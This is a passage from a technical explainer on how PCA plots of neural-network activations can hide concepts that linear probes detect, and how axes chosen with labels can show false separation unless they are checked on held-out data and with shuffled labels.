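| 2 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth coordinate has a total variance of $1 + 3^2 = 10$, because each class mean lies 3 units from the overall mean. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the coordinates themselves, in order of total variance. The plot shows coordinates 1 and 2, which account for 164 of the 180 units of variance, or 91%.

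Neither of these coordinates differs between the classes, so the two class means coincide in the plot, the colours mix evenly, and no classifier using only the plotted scores can do better than guessing. But a probe that checks whether the fourth coordinate is positive is correct with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%. The concept is the third component, so plotting that component against the first would show two distinct bands.

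Sparse PCA gives the same plot for any limit on the number of coordinates, because each ordinary component already uses only one.

The fourth coordinate would need a variance above 64 to appear in the plot, so the class means would have to be almost 16 apart instead of 6. The extra distance would barely improve the probe's accuracy, which is already 99.9%.

### The condition for reaching the plot

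Let $p$ be the share of positive examples, $D$ the distance between the class means, and $\sigma^2$ the variance within each class along the line that joins them. The total variance along this line is

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)D^2.$$

If the activations vary along this line independently of all other directions, the line is itself a principal component. It appears in a two-axis plot when

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)D^2 > \lambda,$$

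where $\lambda$ is the second-largest variance among the other components. The accuracy of a probe depends on something else, the ratio $D/\sigma$. For equally common classes it is $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$, and $\lambda$ does not enter into it. A concept can therefore have a large enough gap for a probe and far too small a gap for the plot.

A plot is more likely to leave out a rare concept, because $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 when 50% of the examples are positive to 0.09 at 10% and 0.0475 at 5%. In the six-coordinate example, the fourth coordinate's variance would fall to 4.24 with 10% positive examples, just enough to stay in third place. With 5%, it would fall to 2.71 and the concept would become the fourth component, even though the gap would still be six standard deviations wide.

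When the line between the means is not a component, the concept is spread over several. Let $d_k$ be the gap between the class means along ordinary component $k$, and $\lambda_k$ the variance of that component. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the separation available from any chosen set of components follows from

$$S = \sum_k \frac{d_k^2}{\lambda_k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \frac{S}{1 - p(1-p)S}.$$

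Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the means along the best direction, measured in within-class standard deviations. In the example, the first two components add nothing to $S$, and the third gives $S = 36/10 = 3.6$. Then $\Delta^2 = 3.6/(1 - 0.9) = 36$, so the means are 6 standard deviations apart.

PCA ranks components by $\lambda_k$ alone, but a component contributes $d_k^2/\lambda_k$ to $S$. Discarding low-variance components before trying to separate two groups can therefore discard the ones that separate them, as the statistician Chang pointed out in 1983. A researcher with labeled data can compute $d_k^2/\lambda_k$ for the first 50 components to see which ones reflect the concept. Sparse components usually have correlated scores, so their individual contributions don't add up to $S$. For them, $S = d^\top (V^\top C V)^{-1} d$, where $d$ lists the gaps along the components.

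A moderate in-plane share does not guarantee a visible separation either. Suppose the means in the example also differ by 4 on the first coordinate. The first component then tilts slightly towards the fourth coordinate, and the difference of means has an in-plane share of 0.37. The class means are 4.4 apart on the plot, but each class has a standard deviation of 10 along the same axis, so the best line on the plot classifies only 59% of examples correctly.

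### What rescaling changes

Changing the units of a coordinate does not affect how well an unpenalised probe can separate the classes, but it can change which principal component contains the concept. If we triple every value of the fourth coordinate, the probe can use a third of the weight and produce the same scores. However, the coordinate's variance rises from 10 to 90, which moves the concept from the third component to the second, the plot's vertical axis. Dividing the original values by ten instead reduces the variance to 0.1 and moves the concept to the last component.

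A network can compensate for a small variance in the same way as the probe, because the next layer multiplies the activations by its own weights. A quantity can therefore matter to the output without having a large variance.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the advantage of coordinates 1 and 2, but it doesn't favour the concept. All six coordinates then have variance 1 and no correlation, so every direction has the same variance. With real samples, chance correlations would determine the axes. The in-plane share of the difference of means would average about a third, or only 0.05% with 4,096 such coordinates.

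After this scaling, PCA favours directions that many coordinates share. Suppose a seventh coordinate also has class means of 3 and −3, with independent noise of variance 1, so its correlation with the fourth coordinate is 0.9. In the scaled data, their shared direction has variance 1.9 and becomes the first component. In the unscaled data, it has variance 19 and remains third. Scaling can thus reveal a concept that several neurons carry, but it does the same for any other shared property.

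### An easy feature that hides a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, produced this situation in trained networks. They trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. Each feature was present in half of the data, and the trained networks identified both perfectly on held-out lists.

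The last hidden layer's activations formed two clusters when plotted on their first two ordinary principal components, and these clusters matched the easy feature exactly. The hard feature had no visible effect on the plot. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reported that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%.

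The hard feature was on the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three or four easy features alongside the hard one, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively. In one network, they kept only the leading components and measured the network's accuracy on each feature. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The hard feature may need the fourth component in this test because the network's output weights were trained on the full activations. A new classifier might have needed only three.

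The network also used the hard feature. Adding a suitably scaled difference between the average activations for the feature's two values reversed the network's output for that feature on every test input and left its output for the easy feature unchanged. The hard feature required a smaller change to the activations than the easy one, as its lower variance would suggest.

Two causes explain most of the imbalance. First, networks learn the easy feature first, and its variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways, so the variance associated with that feature spreads over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its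 four inputs.

How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to rare features receiving fewer training updates. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If the distance between the mean activations with and without the feature is the same, the rarer feature explains only 0.09/0.25, or 36%, as much variance. In transformers trained on sentences from an artificial English grammar, the identity of the noun filling a role explained much more variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural. A plot of such a layer could show the nouns clearly but hide their grammatical number.

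The pattern has exceptions, so a concept's difficulty does not reliably predict where it will appear. In image networks with the ResNet architecture, trained on pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned shape last. Adding other objects to the pictures reversed this. In some small networks trained with Adam and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), the hard feature also came to account for slightly more variance than the easy one.

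All of these plots used ordinary PCA, but the follow-up results suggest that sparse PCA would have the same problem. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. Sparse PCA picks a few high-variance neurons, so it would probably show the easy feature again. Hard features were also concentrated in fewer neurons in the 2024 experiments, but sparse PCA has no labels to guide it to them.

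### Image classes in low-variance components

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, measured how many components a classifier needs at different depths of one network. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard data set, into ten classes with 92.5% accuracy. They scaled each coordinate of the activations to the same standard deviation and fitted PCA to the activations from the training images. They then trained three kinds of classifier on a growing number of components and tested them on new images.

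In the first four of the network's eight main blocks, a linear classifier kept getting more accurate as Harley and colleagues added components, up to the full set. The low-variance components must therefore have contained information about the classes. A classifier that chose the nearest class mean stopped improving after about 100 components. A third, which took a vote among the ten nearest training images, became less accurate beyond that point. The choice of classifier therefore partly determines how much information the low-variance components seem to contain.

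In the later blocks, 6 to 8, by contrast, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy, even though they held only 20% to 40% of the variance. Harley and colleagues connect this to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to map all examples of a class close to their class mean.

A plot can show ten classes clearly while explaining only 22% of the variance. If the ten class means are all equally far apart and the examples sit almost exactly on them, the variance is spread evenly over nine directions. Two components then hold 2/9 of it, or 22%, and three hold 33%. The six-coordinate plot, by contrast, explained 91% of the variance and showed neither of its two classes.

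Tight clusters can hide distinctions within them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes and dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 using only the merged labels. An ordinary PCA plot of the last layer showed five compact clusters, as neural collapse predicts.

Yang and colleagues then examined each cluster separately with t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Each cluster split into two groups that matched the original classes. To test how much information remained, they used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class in two and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten labels. The probe reached over 93% accuracy on the original test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten original labels. Because the clustering did not identify which group belonged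 to which class, they tried every way of matching groups to classes and reported the best result.

This is possible because the condition for reaching the plot depends on variance. Two subclasses with means 0.6 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, are as separable as the two classes in the six-coordinate example, but they contribute only 0.1 units of variance. If the five main clusters are 10 units apart, each pair of subclasses looks like a single blob.

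A cluster that looks compact on a plot may or may not have such structure. Yang and colleagues found it in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design. It was also weaker when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on broad categories, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them.

### True and false claims in varied text

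The choice of text can affect a plot of a language model's activations as much as the choice of layer. Long and colleagues plotted activations from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three data sets. One contained 1,496 statements built from a single template, "The city of [city] is in [country]". On the first two ordinary principal components, true and false statements began to separate at layer 8, were almost linearly separable by layer 14, and stayed apart up to layer 32.

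The classes overlapped on the other two data sets, which contained open-domain claims. One had 4,450 claims written by an earlier language model, such as "Crazy ants have taken over Cape Canaveral." The other had 31,960 statements about facts such as a person's language or a country's official religion. The varied wording of these sentences corresponds to a large $\lambda$ in the condition for a concept to appear in the plot.

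Long and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements and their negations, then tested them on 14 other data sets, including the two where PCA showed no separation. When the model was instructed to be truthful, logistic regression predicted its True or False answer with an average accuracy of 77% at layer 16, and a probe designed to separate truth from negation reached 83%. Accuracy on the open-domain claims could be lower, because these averages include 12 data sets of more regular sentences. The results suggest that some separation remains where the plot shows none, but they are much less clear-cut than those for Lampinen and colleagues' networks, which had perfect accuracy on the hidden feature.

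### Concept directions and the output vocabulary

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) make a broader claim in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They examined 27 concepts in 17 language models and found that concept directions tend to avoid the high-variance directions of the output vocabulary matrix. This matrix has one row per token, and the model multiplies it by the final activation to score each possible next token. Acharya and colleagues did not subtract the mean row, so its high-variance directions are those along which the rows have the largest average squared values. PCA plots would miss most concepts by default if concept directions also avoided the directions in which activations vary most, but the two sets of high-variance directions can differ.

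The concepts came from word pairs such as male and female terms, countries and their capitals, or two forms of a verb. Acharya and colleagues fed the words to each model one at a time and took the difference of means in the last layer. They then split each concept direction $v$ among the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the vocabulary matrix's second-moment matrix, using

$$E_i = \frac{(v \cdot u_i)^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

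This is the in-plane share for a single axis. They added up these shares, starting with the largest eigenvalue, until they had covered half of the concept direction. On average, the eigenvectors needed for this held 92.6% of the vocabulary variance, compared with 75.8% for random directions. But Llama-3.2-3B showed essentially no difference from random directions, and the difference was reversed in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B.

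Subtraction alone could have produced this result. The two words in a pair have much in common, and if what they share lies along high-variance directions, subtracting one word's activation from the other's removes it. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes, neither of which requires this subtraction. They gave each direction a score that is negative when most of the direction lies among the low-variance eigenvectors. The sparse autoencoder directions averaged −0.24 in Gemma-2-2B, −0.28 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe directions averaged −0.17 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.19 in Qwen2.5-3B.

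Random directions also score below zero, because a random direction is spread evenly over all the eigenvectors and most of those have low variance. A negative score alone therefore doesn't show that concepts avoid the high-variance directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, random directions scored −0.175, probe directions −0.185 and differences of means −0.272. The probes in this model barely differ from chance, and subtraction may account for much of the stronger result for differences of means. The sparse autoencoder evidence is better, because nearly all the concepts in Gemma-2-2B lay further into the low-variance directions than random directions did.

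Acharya and colleagues also tested where activations carry grammatical information. They projected activations from eight models onto the top tenth of the eigenvectors and, separately, onto the bottom tenth, then trained classifiers to identify parts of speech. Accuracy was 55% to 64% with the top tenth, 51% to 63% with the bottom tenth, and 78% to 86% with the full activations. The top tenth did better in six models, and the bottom tenth in the two Qwen 2.5 models. The information was therefore spread widely across the eigenvectors, with only a slight difference between the two ends.

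Acharya and colleagues conclude that PCA plots risk missing concepts. The experiments with small networks and image classifiers support this more directly, because they measured the variance of activations. Acharya and colleagues themselves say that activation variance might show a different structure.

### Data sets that put the concept first

In other cases, the leading component corresponds to the concept, as it does for the single-template statements about cities and the curated true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark plotted. Researchers often build such data sets to vary in little besides the concept, which makes this result much more likely.

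Suppose that in the six-coordinate example, the first coordinate follows the topic of a sentence and the second its length. A researcher who uses only sentences of similar topic and length might reduce the variances of these coordinates from 100 and 64 to 1 each. The total variance then falls from 180 to 18, and the fourth coordinate holds 10 of those 18 units, or 56%. The concept becomes the first component and is plotted on the horizontal axis, although the network, the layer and the distance between the class means have not changed.

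In the real layer that Poulis and colleagues measured, the truth direction's share of the variance also depended heavily on the task. A concept's place among the components therefore depends on both the layer and the data set. A clean split on templated sentences is good evidence that the layer distinguishes those sentences, but it gives little reason to expect the same split with ordinary text.

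Training can have the same effect as carefully selecting inputs. The classes dominated the later blocks of Harley and colleagues' network because it was trained only to tell them apart. A language model has to predict the next token in any kind of text, so its layers represent much that is unrelated to the concept a researcher wants to plot.

### The first component compared with the difference of means

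Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared several methods for detecting concepts, using 500 concepts from a published list of sparse autoencoder features. They had a language model write texts that expressed each concept. For each concept, they fitted the methods to 144 examples, half of them positive, and tested whether the resulting directions could detect the concept in about 72 new texts. The test texts included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. They repeated this at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

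The figures below are the average probability that a positive text scores higher than a negative one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| First principal component | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

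A classifier that used only word counts averaged 0.914, so the concepts were not hard to detect. The first component still did only moderately better than chance, and at layer 20 of the larger model it was close to chance.

Wu and colleagues fitted PCA to the positive examples only, but they found no significant difference when they used all the examples. Using only positive examples could have put PCA at a disadvantage, because a concept that every text contains might vary little among them. A more important limit is that they tested only one component. A plot shows two, and the second might have captured some of the concepts that the first missed. The comparison also included ordinary PCA but not sparse PCA.

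The difference of means has an advantage over PCA because it uses the labels, and Wu and colleagues call PCA's result impressive for a method that doesn't. But for someone reading a plot, the size of the gap matters more than whether the comparison was fair. The same activations scored 0.942 along the difference of means and 0.652 along the direction that PCA would have used as the horizontal axis.

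In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that PCA relies on variance aligning with the features of interest, which may not happen in neural networks. They add that PCA forces its components to be perpendicular, whereas the underlying features can overlap. PCA can locate some information in a network better than sparse autoencoders can, but it generally does worse than simple methods that use labels. They recommend it for small-scale work and as a baseline. Their judgement of its performance draws heavily on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so the two should not count as independent evidence. The argument about variance does not depend on the benchmark and also applies to sparse PCA.

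## Choosing axes that contain the concept direction

If a PCA plot misses a concept, a researcher with labels can use them to choose better axes. Four common methods are to use a probe's weight vector as one axis, plot the plane through three classes' weight vectors, compute a separate component for each class, or animate a tour through many projections. The published examples below use ordinary PCA or no PCA. Plots whose axes were chosen using labels can show separation in data that contain none.

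### A probe direction and the largest remaining component

The most direct method puts the probe's weight vector on the horizontal axis:

1. Train a linear probe on the full activations, and scale its weight vector $w$ to length 1 to get $\hat w$.
2. Compute each activation's horizontal score, $h = \hat w \cdot (x - \mu)$.
3. Subtract this part from the activation, which leaves the remainder $r = (x - \mu) - h\hat w$.
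4. Run ordinary PCA on the remainders and use the first component as the vertical axis.
5. Draw the boundary as the vertical line $h = -(w \cdot \mu + b)/\|w\|$.

The remainders have no variance along $\hat w$, so the two axes are perpendicular. The probe's score depends only on $h$, so, unlike on most PCA plots, the boundary is a true straight line and every dot lies on the side the probe assigns it to.

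In the six-coordinate example, the axes are the fourth coordinate, which the probe uses, and the first coordinate, which is the largest remaining component. The plot shows two tall bands whose centres are 6 apart, with the boundary halfway between them. This plot shows the concept, which the earlier one did not, but the explained variance falls from 91% to $(10 + 100)/180$, or 61%.

Poulis and colleagues used this layout for their plots of true and false statements. It shows how well the probe separates the classes and whether the largest other source of variation is related to the split. It hides all other directions and can make the class means look too close together. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker measured, the means would appear at only 25% to 46% of their true distance along an axis near the best probe. To show the full distance, the researcher can replace the vertical axis with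 the part of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ perpendicular to $\hat w$. The boundary is still a line, but the plot no longer shows the largest remaining component.

A sparse component fitted to the remainders may not be perpendicular to $\hat w$. To make the axes perpendicular, the researcher can limit the probe to a few neurons and fit the sparse component to the others. This also gives both axes short labels.

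### The plane through three classes' weight vectors

A network that sorts inputs into classes already contains a linear classifier, its last layer. This layer gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $x$ is the activation of the layer before it, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, call $w_k$ the template of class $k$ and use three templates to define a plot:

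1. Choose three classes.
2. Find two perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane through their templates.
3. Project the activations of examples from these classes onto that plane.

The difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2 is $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot x + (b_1 - b_2)$. Since $w_1 - w_2$ lies in the plane, a dot's position determines this difference exactly. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the plot shows the boundaries between the three classes exactly, as straight lines. But it doesn't show whether a fourth class scores higher than all three.

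Müller and colleagues used the plane to study label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the correct class slightly below full confidence. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, smoothing turned broad clusters into tight ones at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7% with smoothing and 86.8% without it, so tight clusters on such a plot are poor evidence that a network is more accurate.

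The plots also suggested that smoothing removes information about how much an image resembles other classes. Images of poodles lay at varying distances from the cluster for tench, a kind of fish, but smoothing almost eliminated this variation. Müller and colleagues tested the idea by training small "student" networks to imitate larger ones on handwritten digits. The larger network made fewer errors when trained with smoothing than without (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

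Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, used the same kind of plane to compare label smoothing with their own alternative. They plotted 80 images from each of three ImageNet classes and concluded that their method separates classes better and preserves more variation within them. The choice of classes matters a great deal, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow about 166 million such planes. They chose some classes because they look alike and others because one of the two models confused them. Choosing classes that one model confuses could make that model look worse, but they included such cases for both models. Measurements on full activations are stronger evidence than the plots. In a ResNet-50, the average distance within a class on new images was 0.300 with their method and 0.254 with label smoothing, and an index of class separation was 0.497 against 0.461.

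For a language model, the output vectors of three tokens can serve as templates for the final activation. Other layers have no templates, but a three-class probe can supply them. With only two classes, the templates give one direction, $w_1 - w_2$, so the second axis must be chosen another way, for example by using the largest remaining component.

### A component for each class

Templates describe how a classifier separates the classes. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, instead compute one vector from each class's own activations and plot the scores on two of these vectors. They list three ways to define the vector for a class:

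- the direction from the overall mean to the class mean
- the direction along which the class's activations have the largest average squared distance from the overall mean
- the first ordinary principal component of the class, after centring on the class's own mean

They used the third definition and chose the sign so that the class mean scores higher than the overall mean. The vectors of two classes are not generally perpendicular, so the plot needs the same correction as one with overlapping sparse components.

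In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the vectors for cars and trucks were nearly parallel in the early layers and almost perpendicular by layer 18. Trucks tended to have positive scores on the car vector at layer 30, but their scores were negative by layer 46. Hoyt and Owen conclude that the layers between 30 and 46 separated these two easily confused classes.

The third definition also shows variation within a class. In a network that classified pictures of clothing, the scores of bags on the bag vector formed two humps. Bags in one hump had handles well above the body, and bags in the other had no handles or handles close to the body. The humps were clear by layer 27 and had nearly merged by the last layer. Sandals also formed two humps in the middle layers, with flat sandals at one extreme and high-heeled sandals at the other. The t-SNE plots had not divided sandals into two clear groups.

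However, this definition can miss the difference between classes completely. In the six-coordinate example, both classes vary most along the first coordinate, so both have the same vector and the concept doesn't appear. The second definition also picks the first coordinate, because the average squared distance is 100 along it and only 10 along the fourth. The first definition finds the fourth coordinate, but with two classes the mean vectors always lie on one line and provide only one axis. Hoyt and Owen's choice worked because many of their classes formed long clouds that pointed away from a shared centre, so the main direction within each of those classes was also roughly the direction that distinguished it.

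### Tours through many projections

A tour replaces the single plot with an animation. The software rotates the data smoothly in the full space and projects them onto the screen at each moment. A grand tour follows a random path that eventually comes close to every possible view.

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applies this method mainly to the ten class probabilities that small image classifiers produce. PCA has difficulty with such data because, if all classes are equally common, many directions have similar variance and the first two components are not much more informative than the third. The paper's tool also lets users drag the ends of the axes to choose a view. In one such view of clothing images, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay along the edges of a triangle, so any confusion was usually between two of the three. Pullovers,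 coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, so the network sometimes confused all three.

A tour also keeps its axes when the data change, so Li and colleagues could follow a digit classifier through training and see it learn to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In t-SNE plots of the same epochs, all the points moved, and these changes were hard to find.

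Random tours become useless in wide layers. For a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions, the probability that a random plane gives it an in-plane share above $s$ is

$$(1 - s)^{(d-2)/2}.$$

The probability that a random two-dimensional view captures more than half of a concept direction's squared length is 1 in 16 in ten dimensions, but about 1 in $10^{616}$ in 4,096 dimensions. A tour of a wide layer therefore has to run in a smaller space, but using PCA to reduce the layer first can remove a low-variance concept.

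Hoyt and Owen used the space spanned by their ten class vectors. Random views of this space showed that the classes pointed away from a common centre but revealed little about how they were related. A planned tour, which moved between chosen pairs of classes such as cars and trucks, was easier to interpret.

### Separation in pure noise

Probe axes and class vectors both use labels directly. A random tour does not, but a viewer who stops it at the view that best separates the classes has used the labels to choose the axes.

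The following example is constructed. Draw two groups of 50 points from the same standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions and call them class A and class B. Each sample mean has variance $1/50$ in every coordinate, so the difference between the two means has variance $2/50$. The expected squared distance between them is

$$4096 \times \frac{2}{50} = 163.84,$$

so the means are about 12.8 apart. If the horizontal axis runs along the line between them, each class has a standard deviation of about 0.99. The plot shows two compact clusters 13 standard deviations apart. New points from the same distribution have the same average score whichever class they are assigned to, so they show no gap.

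The gap arises because each training point is included in its own class mean. A point has a squared length of about 4,096 and a weight of one fiftieth in the mean, so including it raises its dot product with the difference of means by about $4096/50 \approx 82$. Dividing by the length of the difference, 12.8, shows that each training point shifts 6.4 units towards its own side, which is half of the gap.

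With $m$ examples per class, the gap in pure noise is about $\sqrt{2d/m}$. If the classes have a real distance of $D$, the gap is about $\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/m}$ for the training points and $D^2/\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/m}$ for new points. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives:

| Examples per class | Noise, training points | Noise, new points | Real distance 6, training points | Real distance 6, new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
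| 50 | 12.8 | 0 | 14.1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

With 50 examples per class, a plot of the training points looks almost the same whether the concept is real or not. Plotting new points shows the difference, but a real concept then looks weaker than it is because 50 examples are too few to estimate its direction well.

A rare class can look the most distinctive merely because its mean is estimated from few examples. In pure noise, the mean of 10 examples lies about 20 units from the true mean, while the mean of 1,000 examples lies about 2 units away.

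Class-specific components produce a different illusion. In the same noise, the 50 points of class A have a standard deviation of about 10 along class A's first component, compared with about 1 for the points of class B. Along class B's first component, the two values are swapped. The plot therefore shows a cross, as if each class had its own direction, but new points drawn from the same noise form a single round cloud on these axes.

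### When any labels are separable

A probe can fit noise even more closely than the difference of means. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of ways to split $n$ points in $d$ dimensions into two classes that a flat boundary can separate. It assumes that the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. The number is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

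If $n$ is at most $d + 1$, this equals $2^n$, the number of possible labelings, so a linear probe can fit any labeling. At $n = 2(d+1)$, it can fit exactly half of them. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a probe can fit any labeling of up to 4,097 examples and half of all labelings of 8,194 examples.

To prove the first case, suppose the probe must give every example of one class a score of exactly 1 and every example of the other a score of exactly −1. This gives $n$ linear equations, $w \cdot x_i + b = \pm 1$, in $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant. When the points are in general position and $n$ is at most $d + 1$, the equations have a solution.

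On a plot with this probe's direction as the horizontal axis, all examples of a class lie on one vertical line. In the noise example, the two lines are about 12.6 apart when the probe uses the smallest weights that solve the equations. Penalising large weights makes the fit less exact but does not by itself remove the false gap.

### Between-group PCA in biology

Biologists who compare bone shapes encountered this problem with between-group PCA. This method computes the mean of each group, runs ordinary PCA on those means and projects the individual specimens onto the resulting axes. With two groups, the only axis runs along the difference between their means.

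Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, applied it to random data with no real groups. They divided 120 simulated specimens into three groups of 40 and increased the number of variables from 12 to 120 and then 360. The more variables there were, the more clearly the groups separated on the plot. The axes capture all of the differences between the group means but only a small part of the variation within the groups. For $g$ groups of $m$ specimens and $p$ independent variables, the share of the plotted variance that group differences account for is approximately

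$$\frac{p}{p + g(m-1)}.$$

For two groups of 50 in 4,096 dimensions, this is $4096/4194$, or 98%, although the groups do not differ at all.

The effect was weaker when the variables were correlated. Cardini and colleagues also simulated data with the correlations of real marmot jaws, where ten components held 90% of the variance, and of vervet monkey skulls, where the same share required 56. False separation was smaller for the jaws than for the skulls. The same reasoning applies to activations. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the effective number of dimensions is

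$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

and the false gap along the difference of means is about $\sqrt{2d_{\text{eff}}/m}$ standard deviations. With 50 examples per class and 100 effective dimensions, it is 2 standard deviations instead of 13. But correlation doesn't protect an unpenalised probe in the same way, because the probe can give large weights to directions with little variance. Cover's result holds however unequal the eigenvalues are, provided that the points are in general position.

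Splitting one class at random is a useful test of a projection, because any gap between the halves comes from the method. A figure in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* compares 100 males with two random groups of 50 females. The female groups overlapped completely on the first two ordinary components. Between-group PCA separated the sexes better, classifying 74% of specimens correctly instead of 64%, but it also pulled the female groups slightly apart. Using only the first four ordinary components as input reduced this false difference and still classified 75% correctly. This remedy works when the leading components contain the real difference, but it might discard a low-variance concept that an activation plot has already missed.

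In *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, Cardini and Polly (2020) describe two responses to the problem, either avoiding the method or using it cautiously alongside statistical tests on all the variables. They tested a third, leave-one-out cross-validation, which plots each specimen on axes computed without that specimen. For independent random variables without real groups, group differences accounted for over 75% of the plotted variance at the largest number of variables. Cross-validation reduced this share to nearly zero.

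Cross-validation only partly corrected the problem, because each specimen still helps set the axes on which all the others are plotted. Before cross-validation, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate found significant group differences in the plotted scores in almost every simulation with 60 or more variables. After cross-validation, it still found them in about 15% to 25% of those simulations. Small real differences also remained exaggerated when the variables were independent.

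The correction is easy to apply in R. The `groupPCA` function cross-validates by default, according to R Documentation's *Perform PCA based of the group means' covariance matrix*. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* describes functions in another package, ade4, that cross-validate the plot and test whether the groups differ.

### Sparse PCA after selecting neurons by class

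Sparse PCA does not use labels, so on its own it does not tend to separate arbitrary classes. However, if the researcher first selects the neurons that differ most between the classes, it will tend to separate them.

With the same noise, 50 points per class and 4,096 neurons, the difference between the two class means has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each neuron. In the 20 neurons where this difference is largest, it will be about 0.6 by chance, which puts the class means about 2.8 apart across all 20. The variance along the direction between the means is almost three times the variance within a class, so the first principal component of these neurons closely follows that direction. On the plot, the means are about 2.7 apart, and a line halfway between them correctly classifies nearly 90% of the training points but only half of new points.

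The resulting axis is sparse, with 20 neurons out of 4,096, and the PCA step ignored the labels. A caption that mentions only the PCA step would be accurate but misleading. The same problem arises if the researcher takes a list of neurons from a sparse probe and runs sparse PCA on the same examples.

*A novel insight into differential expression profiles of sporadic cerebral cavernous malformation* studied patients with a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It first identified genes whose activity differed between groups, then ran ordinary PCA on those genes and reported that the samples clustered by group. In one comparison, the first component explained 78.5% of the variance. Selecting genes this way already favoured a separation, so the plot adds little evidence for the groups, though they may well be real.

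### Held-out data and shuffled labels

Dividing the data removes the false separation while keeping the advantage of axes chosen with labels:

1. Split the examples into two parts, keeping all the sentences from one template or about one city together.
2. Use only the first part for every choice that depends on labels, including the neurons, the probe, its penalty, the layer and any view picked from a tour.
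3. Compute scores for the second part with the mean, scaling and axes from the first, and plot these scores with the boundary.
4. Shuffle the labels in the first part, repeat all of step 2, and show the result beside the real plot.

In the noise example, with 50 new points per class, the two class means typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations on the held-out points, compared with 13 on the training points. The researcher can't then go back to step 2 and adjust the axes until the held-out plot looks better, because the second part of the data would no longer be held out.

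The shuffled plot shows how much separation the method produces when the labels are meaningless. If the researcher shuffles the labels after choosing the axes, the colours mix however the axes were chosen, so the comparison is worthless. Control tasks for probes use a similar idea.

It helps to plot both the training and the held-out data, each with the real and the shuffled labels. Suppose the true distance is 6 and there are 50 training examples per class. The two training panels look nearly identical, with a gap of 14.1 for the real labels and about 12.8 for the shuffled ones. In the held-out panels, the gap is 2.5 for the real labels and close to zero for the shuffled ones. A single shuffle can be unusual, so the researcher should repeat it perhaps 100 times and report the range of held-out gaps.

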